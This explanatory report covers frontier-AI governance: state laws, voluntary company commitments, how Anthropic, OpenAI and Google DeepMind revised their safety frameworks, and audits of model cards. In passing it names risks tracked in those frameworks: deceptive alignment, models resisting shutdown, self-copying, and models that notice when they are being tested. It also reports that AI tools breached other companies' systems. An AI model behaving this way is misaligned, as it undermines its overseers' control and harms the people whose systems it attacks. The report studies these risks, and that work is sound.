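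SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider new technology, scientific work and federal or international thresholds. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Those aims favour a compute threshold like 10^26 operations over a test of ability. The legislature has to pass any changes. A good design would include both a regular review and a regulator with the power to amend the definitions, but the European Commission can change its own threshold and hasn't, so California's yearly review may turn out to be more useful than that power.

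Audit requirements returned when the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as largely modelled on those of California and New York, but with yearly independent audits for large developers. The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

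Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied. But the audit concerns the law's framework requirements, and each developer writes its own framework. An auditor may therefore have the same problem as the meat inspectors, who could check whether a plan was followed but not whether it was good.

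California dropped prescribed safeguards but kept the requirement to publish a process, while Colorado cut many of its process requirements. The number of companies involved probably explains much of the difference. A few AI developers already had safety frameworks when California's SB 53 passed, so publishing and following one was a modest extra burden. Colorado's law would have applied to employers, lenders and landlords, most of whom would have had to start from nothing.

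Congress has three major proposals before it in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state rules. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

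## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Congress has passed none of those proposals, so federal safety policy for the largest American developers still relies mainly on the companies' voluntary promises. Presidents and courts have no need to overturn such promises, and nobody withdrew the ones that companies made to the White House in July 2023, so those commitments outlived Executive Order 14110. It is less clear whether the companies kept them.

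### Eight promises with no deadlines

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The three-page text set no dates or measures of success, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

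Even the range of models covered was unclear. The July version applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises cover every leading model released since then if "current" means July 2023, but only models that beat all their rivals if it means the day of each release. The September version compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, so every signatory could have a model that the promises covered.

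In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

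The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | What the scoring found |
|---|---|
| Test models with internal and external red teams | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks the commitments listed |
| Share information about risks | Every company had joined a forum for this; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
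| Protect unreleased model weights | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | Average of 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and proper uses | Every company reported abilities |
| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
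| Help with society's greatest challenges | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |

The 92% is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks, and they account for eight of the 14 perfect scores. The eight signatories that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still the highest for any promise. For model weights, the paper gives 22.9% in one place and 17% in another, but only 17% fits the company scores it lists.

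Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signatories scored 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better, which would mean that some companies kept their promises without changing much.

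### The trouble with scoring public evidence

Only the promise on public reporting committed the companies to publishing anything. A company could protect its model weights very well and still score zero because it hadn't published its methods, and keeping some of those details secret is good security practice. The 17% is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of how easily someone could steal a model. But for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

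The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published themselves, not leaks or press reports, which favours companies that publicise their work well over careful companies that say less. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven showed that any forum they had joined shared information about risks.

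Vague wording also made the scores less reliable. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, but two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on roughly 50%. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too wide for scoring disagreements to explain.

### A document and a deadline

The next large set of promises was more specific. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they promised to publish safety frameworks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included companies outside the White House group, such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in China. The UK government's *Frontier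 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the total had reached 20 by 7 February 2025.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers promised the British government that they would open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. The institute was ready to test the models independently but could not do so until the companies gave it access.

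Companies did better on their Seoul commitments, though their record is far from complete. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Most met the Paris summit deadline, and several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the week or so before it. That timing is decent evidence that the deadline mattered. It mattered less for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks when they signed.

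Some companies that signed the commitments in Seoul still had not published a full framework in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Z.ai and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies were by then sixteen months past the deadline.

A published framework also shows only that a company kept the easiest part of its promise. According to the Index, five American developers have published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

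### Grades from a campaign group

The July 2026 Index, the fourth edition, covers more than whether companies kept their promises. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety" (mostly whether a company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable AI). The institute collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside reviewers graded each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

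Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

The most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the report as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

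There are good reasons to be wary of the grades. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, campaigns for stricter AI rules and organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement, whether it took part in the institute's own survey, and how it engaged with safety regulation. A company can therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute. Two of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, founded their own advocacy groups. Each reviewer's grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one or two harsh reviewers lowered a company's grade.

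These objections matter more for the exact grades than for the ranking. The three questionable indicators all fall under information sharing, so they can hardly explain why Mistral and DeepSeek also got an F for risk assessment. Four companies appear in both the Index and the study by Wang and colleagues. Both rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, though they differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. The two rankings are not fully independent, since both relied heavily on what companies disclose. The finding on pause pledges does not depend on the grading, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

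### Two voluntary frameworks in 2026

The Trump administration has since obtained voluntary commitments of its own. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. In June, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for pre-release testing.

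*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that on 3 August the official said the details of the hacking tests were final, but did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework's text or when companies would start using it.

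*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the exemption in its title. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes confidentiality and security requirements alongside the 30-day testing window. But CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, so outsiders could not judge whether companies were keeping to it, as Wang and colleagues had done for the earlier commitments.

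The second document is public. On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump posted on Truth Social. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the pledge's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

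1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
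4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

The accord and the August framework involve some of the same companies, but they are separate arrangements, and a company could sign one and ignore the other. Under the framework, the government tests a model's hacking ability before release. The accord covers a wider set of risks and also applies during training and use, but the companies do the monitoring and hire the auditor, and none of the four layers requires them to submit a model to the government.

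Neither creates a legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

At first the accord had no deadlines, the same weakness as in 2023. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The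 list names SpaceX where the September text had xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The accord is much more specific than the 2023 text. It is also narrower, with nothing on watermarks, bias or rewards for outsiders who find flaws. It has six signatories, down from 16, and Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among them. The companies promised public reports in 2023, but the accord's auditors report to the board, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

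The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

### Which promises companies kept

| Promise | Named product | Date | Outside checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | A few, such as bug bounties | None | None | Average score of 53% on public evidence |
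| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Access for testing | None | UK AI Safety Institute | Three of four companies had not given access after five months |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A published safety framework | February 2025 | None | Twelve companies had published by December 2025, out of 20 signatories |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor, a team and a timetable | Added in December | Auditor hired by the company | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

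There are too few cases, each involving different companies, to separate the effect of one feature from another. They do show that making a promise specific is not enough to ensure that companies keep it. Half the signatories scored zero on the commitment to bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, even though it was among the most concrete of the 2023 promises and companies have every reason to advertise such a program.

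Setting a deadline seems to help, given the rush before the Paris summit. However, the Seoul deadline was for a document, which a company can write in a few weeks. A deadline might be less effective for a promise to change how a company trains or secures its models.

It is plausible that companies keep their commitments better when an outsider checks them, but this has barely been tested. Bletchley shows that naming a checker achieves little if companies control its access. Written agreements between a company and an agency look more promising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for the 2023 commitment to share information with the government, and they did so by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly.

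Self-interest probably explains which commitments companies kept as much as anything in the text does. Every signatory reported what its models could do, which also served to advertise them. Far fewer showed that they had done work that costs money and attracts no customers, such as guarding against theft by their own staff. The pause pledges would have been the most expensive to keep, and four leading companies weakened or abandoned them.

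Law can give companies a stronger reason to keep their commitments. The Index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. California's SB 53 has made the central promise from Seoul a legal duty for the largest developers. Mistral fits this explanation less well, because it still had no full public framework in June 2026 even though EU law applies to it. However, the European Commission could not fine it until August.

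## How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped the pause pledges in their safety frameworks. The companies date each version, and Anthropic also logs its changes, so outsiders can check what a pledge required when a model came close to triggering it.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic (2023) grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and put its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, shows how a safety framework works:

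1. Name a danger. One was that a model might help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon.
2. Set a capability threshold. A model crossed this one if access to it substantially increased the risk, compared with having search engines and textbooks.
3. Test for it. Anthropic would look for warning signs during training, and would count any ability that further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring out.
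4. Apply the safeguards or stop. Protection against theft had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model, and protection against misuse before it released one. Otherwise Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part.

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can apply to a small model, but someone has to judge whether the model would substantially help an attacker. Under a voluntary framework, the developer makes that judgement about its own product.

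### Three companies, a dozen versions

The dates for Anthropic come from the change notes on its website (Anthropic, 2026), and those for Google come from Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Framework | Main changes to what it covers |
|---|---|---|
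| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Thresholds for catastrophic misuse and for a model copying itself without human help |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds AI research; self-copying now triggers only more testing |
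| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developer would reject |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds help to state weapons programmes; splits AI research into two thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrows the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown |
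| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Raises security against misuse; merges misalignment with machine-learning research |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold for the second time since the rewrite |

The promises to stop changed more than the list of dangers.

| Framework | When the company would stop | What rivals' conduct changes | Outside review |
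|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Nothing; rivals' dangerous models are no excuse | Outside experts help design tests |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them | Whether Anthropic must delay | Required for heavily redacted reports on models past the AI research threshold |
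| OpenAI, 2023 | If a model still rates "critical" after safeguards | Nothing stated | Audits of test results |
| OpenAI, 2025 | If a "Critical" model lacks safeguards during development | OpenAI may relax its own requirements | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | If a model nears a danger level before safeguards are ready, unless extra precautions suffice | Nothing stated | Left for future work |
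| Google DeepMind, 2025–2026 | No general promise to pause; plans safeguards for each level | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Where required or appropriate |

### The biological weapons threshold

Anthropic's first threshold for misuse was a single sentence about "substantially" greater risk. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more specific. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still refers to people with that level of training, but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

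The threshold above it changed more. In 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The July 2026 version covers models that could help a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be novel and able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The test remained hard to apply even with more exact wording. In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

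Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. In May 2025 it turned on ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet its own standard. This is the clearest case of a framework leading a developer to build something it might otherwise have put off, though it rests on the company's own account.

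In the same month, Anthropic relaxed the security requirements of ASL-3. Version 2.2 of its framework no longer required defences against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing because Anthropic changed the requirement just before the standard was due to apply.

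The handling of cyberattacks shows how much the choice of thresholds matters. In 2025 Anthropic listed them among the abilities to watch but set no threshold, and none of its four current thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework has covered them since 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. In December the UK AI Security Institute said its own tests supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

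"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model at the level below needs adequate safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model also needs them during development. A warning before release is therefore useful, but if a model reaches "Critical" partway through training, the warning can come too late to put the development safeguards in place.

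### What happened when Anthropic reached its research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and even greater acceleration is likely to follow.

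Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much compute each year and also get three times as much from each operation. The combined yearly gain is

3 × 3 = 9

and two such years make 9 × 9 = 81. A doubled pace would therefore be an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic changed this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. After the July change, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research but other factors were slowing it by as much. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation of the company's August report, covered the models as of 15 July, only a week after the second change. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those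 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figures behind the disagreement. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Measurements this rough cannot establish whether a company is above or below 2.

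On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, which it did not name. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

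Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required AI that dramatically accelerated research to have, as its main safeguard, at least enough security to stop state-level thieves. By the time Anthropic reached that threshold, its 2026 policy had moved security of roughly that strength to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. At the threshold, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its search for ways round its safeguards, and publish the findings.

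On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that its current models remain available. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

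So a company can pause without having promised to. But Amodei presented the six-week delay as proactive and did not say that the policy required it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay is a real setback for a company in a race, but Anthropic can shorten or extend it as it likes.

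Outside review is newer and looks more promising. METR saw a private version of the August report and much other confidential data before Anthropic had declared the threshold met, and so before its policy clearly required a review. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers learned METR's conclusions but could not check much of its reasoning. It is also unclear whether the review duty applies yet, because it covers models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met in anticipation of models it has not named.

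### Learning from use, or loosening?

Anthropic said it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 mainly because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

Ambiguity in a threshold justifies rewording it, but is a poor reason to weaken the promise to stop, since the 2025 policy already treated the model as dangerous in doubtful cases.

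Anthropic argued that some requirements were out of reach, quoting a report in which the research organisation RAND called its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But the 2026 policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, for automated research. SL4 may also be beyond a single company, but the quotation isn't evidence of that.

The argument about rivals is the strongest of the three. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses influence. But Anthropic had already considered rivals in 2023 and decided that a catastrophic risk from their models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours". It also conceded in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The change therefore looks more like a new strategy than a lesson from using the policy.

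Earlier revisions fit the companies' explanation better. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for self-copying was a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. Thirteen months later the company decided that a model at that level did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It also dropped a requirement to show a sixfold safety margin, because its testing methods could not support such an exact figure. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that teams would not rush. The change also made deadlines easier for the company to meet, but a three-day delay is little evidence of bad faith.

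A change Anthropic made in March 2025 supports the critics. The company had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise two months before it turned on ASL-3 safeguards, when the promise was about to take effect. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat groups, which may well be true.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the risks of misaligned models used inside the company. But the critic thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its safeguards sections did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

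A new clause also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how freely OpenAI can use the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

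OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced because the old top level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Five months later, Google instead added a category for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs, along with the risk that a model might resist being shut down or modified, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

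Some revisions strengthened the frameworks, so the critics' charge is too broad if it means that every revision weakened one. In April 2026 Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis. The analysis judged the update an improvement but found its governance section thin, with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic added regular risk reports and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

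Anthropic also replaced some hard commitments with public goals that it grades itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and finished almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or beat the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws. This work is useful, and is evidence that companies can meet goals that aren't binding. But Anthropic already had a technical plan for this goal when it chose it, which makes it a much easier test than stopping a valuable model.

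Companies have therefore tended to strengthen the parts of their frameworks that require reporting and review, and to loosen the parts that would make them stop. They also made their early rules less specific as they gained experience, whereas Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving to rules. Anthropic found fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid", so it now describes the kind of argument a developer should make for safety. This fits Kaplow's reasoning, since the company had written detailed rules before anyone knew what good practice was.

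### When publishing a framework became a duty

Other companies copied the format. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, credits these frameworks with laying a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give their frameworks to the AI Office, reassess them at least yearly, and log how and why each version changed. Anthropic was already doing much of this voluntarily, but large developers in California can no longer quietly stop.

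The law can also lead a company to restore a risk category it has dropped. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four, including harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category OpenAI had removed about a year earlier.

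That document is separate from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and said that the older framework included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company experiment with its voluntary policy without rewriting its legal paperwork. However, regulators may have trouble enforcing the more ambitious promises if those appear only in the voluntary policy.

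Safety frameworks have lasted much better than the promises in them. All three companies still name dangers, set capability levels and match safeguards to those levels, and the law now gives them a reason to continue. But neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to keep a pause promise from an earlier version of its framework. SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking its published framework, which gives companies a reason to make promises they are sure they can keep. A developer that expects to break a promise can usually revise the framework first and publish an explanation.

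## Audits and experiments on model cards and ethics codes

Outsiders usually have to read a model's card to find out how a company applied its safety framework to that model. Nobody owns the card format, so there are no official editions to compare. But developers have published many cards, and researchers have counted what is in them and tested whether adding one changes anything.

### A form for single-purpose models

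*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany every released model. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it in January 2019. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

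"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes completed model cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Both are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so a reader can measure how often they are wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of those groups. Suppose a smile detector is right for 98% of young men and older women, but only 82% of older men and young women. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 90% for men, women, young people and older people, so the gap appears only when results are broken down by sex and age together.

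Model cards still work for classifiers. In November 2026 OpenAI published a card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 85 to 90% for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as high. Other developers of these tools publish no cards, so nobody can say whether theirs do better. Mitchell co-wrote the article and has an interest in the format, but the figures come from OpenAI.

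### Where the form stops fitting

Several sections of the card are hard to fill in for a model that can attempt almost any task.

| Section | Smile detector | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding smiles in photographs | Almost anything people do with text |
| Metrics | Error rates | Different for every task |
| Evaluation data | One set of labelled photographs | Dozens of tests, some of them the developer's own |
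| Training data | A public collection of celebrity photographs | Trillions of word fragments, mostly undisclosed |
| Results by group | Age and gender of the person pictured | Could mean the users, or the people the model writes about |

The form also has no natural place to report abilities the developer never intended. A developer could list designing weapons as an out-of-scope use, but that would warn users against it without showing whether the model could design weapons.

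System cards, which include safety tests, grew out of this gap. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and some recent ones also report signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

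Longer model cards have not made models easier to compare, which was one of Mitchell's reasons for wanting a common form. Developers choose different tests, and even when they use the same one, they may give the model different tools or more computing time.

AI developers also vary widely in how much they report. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, across 16 pages of its system card. DeepSeek reported no such evaluations for R1.

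Even a detailed model card may describe something slightly different from what customers use. OpenAI ran the safety tests in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card on the model without system-level safeguards. That is a sensible way to check the model itself, but the results don't measure how well the finished product blocks harmful requests.

### What developers fill in and what they leave blank

The largest audit, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111, or 42.8%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords to identify which sections the developer had filled in.

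| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they built a model and left out how well it worked. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, which comes to about 4% of all cards. Those results usually covered the whole test set, so developers largely ignored the request for results by group.

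Software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections. The share of model cards with such a section was rising, while the share with a limitations or evaluation section was falling. Automation may therefore be the easiest way to get a section filled in, although software that measures electricity use cannot identify a model's unsafe uses.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on the same site in January 2026. All but two had a card. Most heavily downloaded models already had one in 2022, so this is less of an improvement than it seems.

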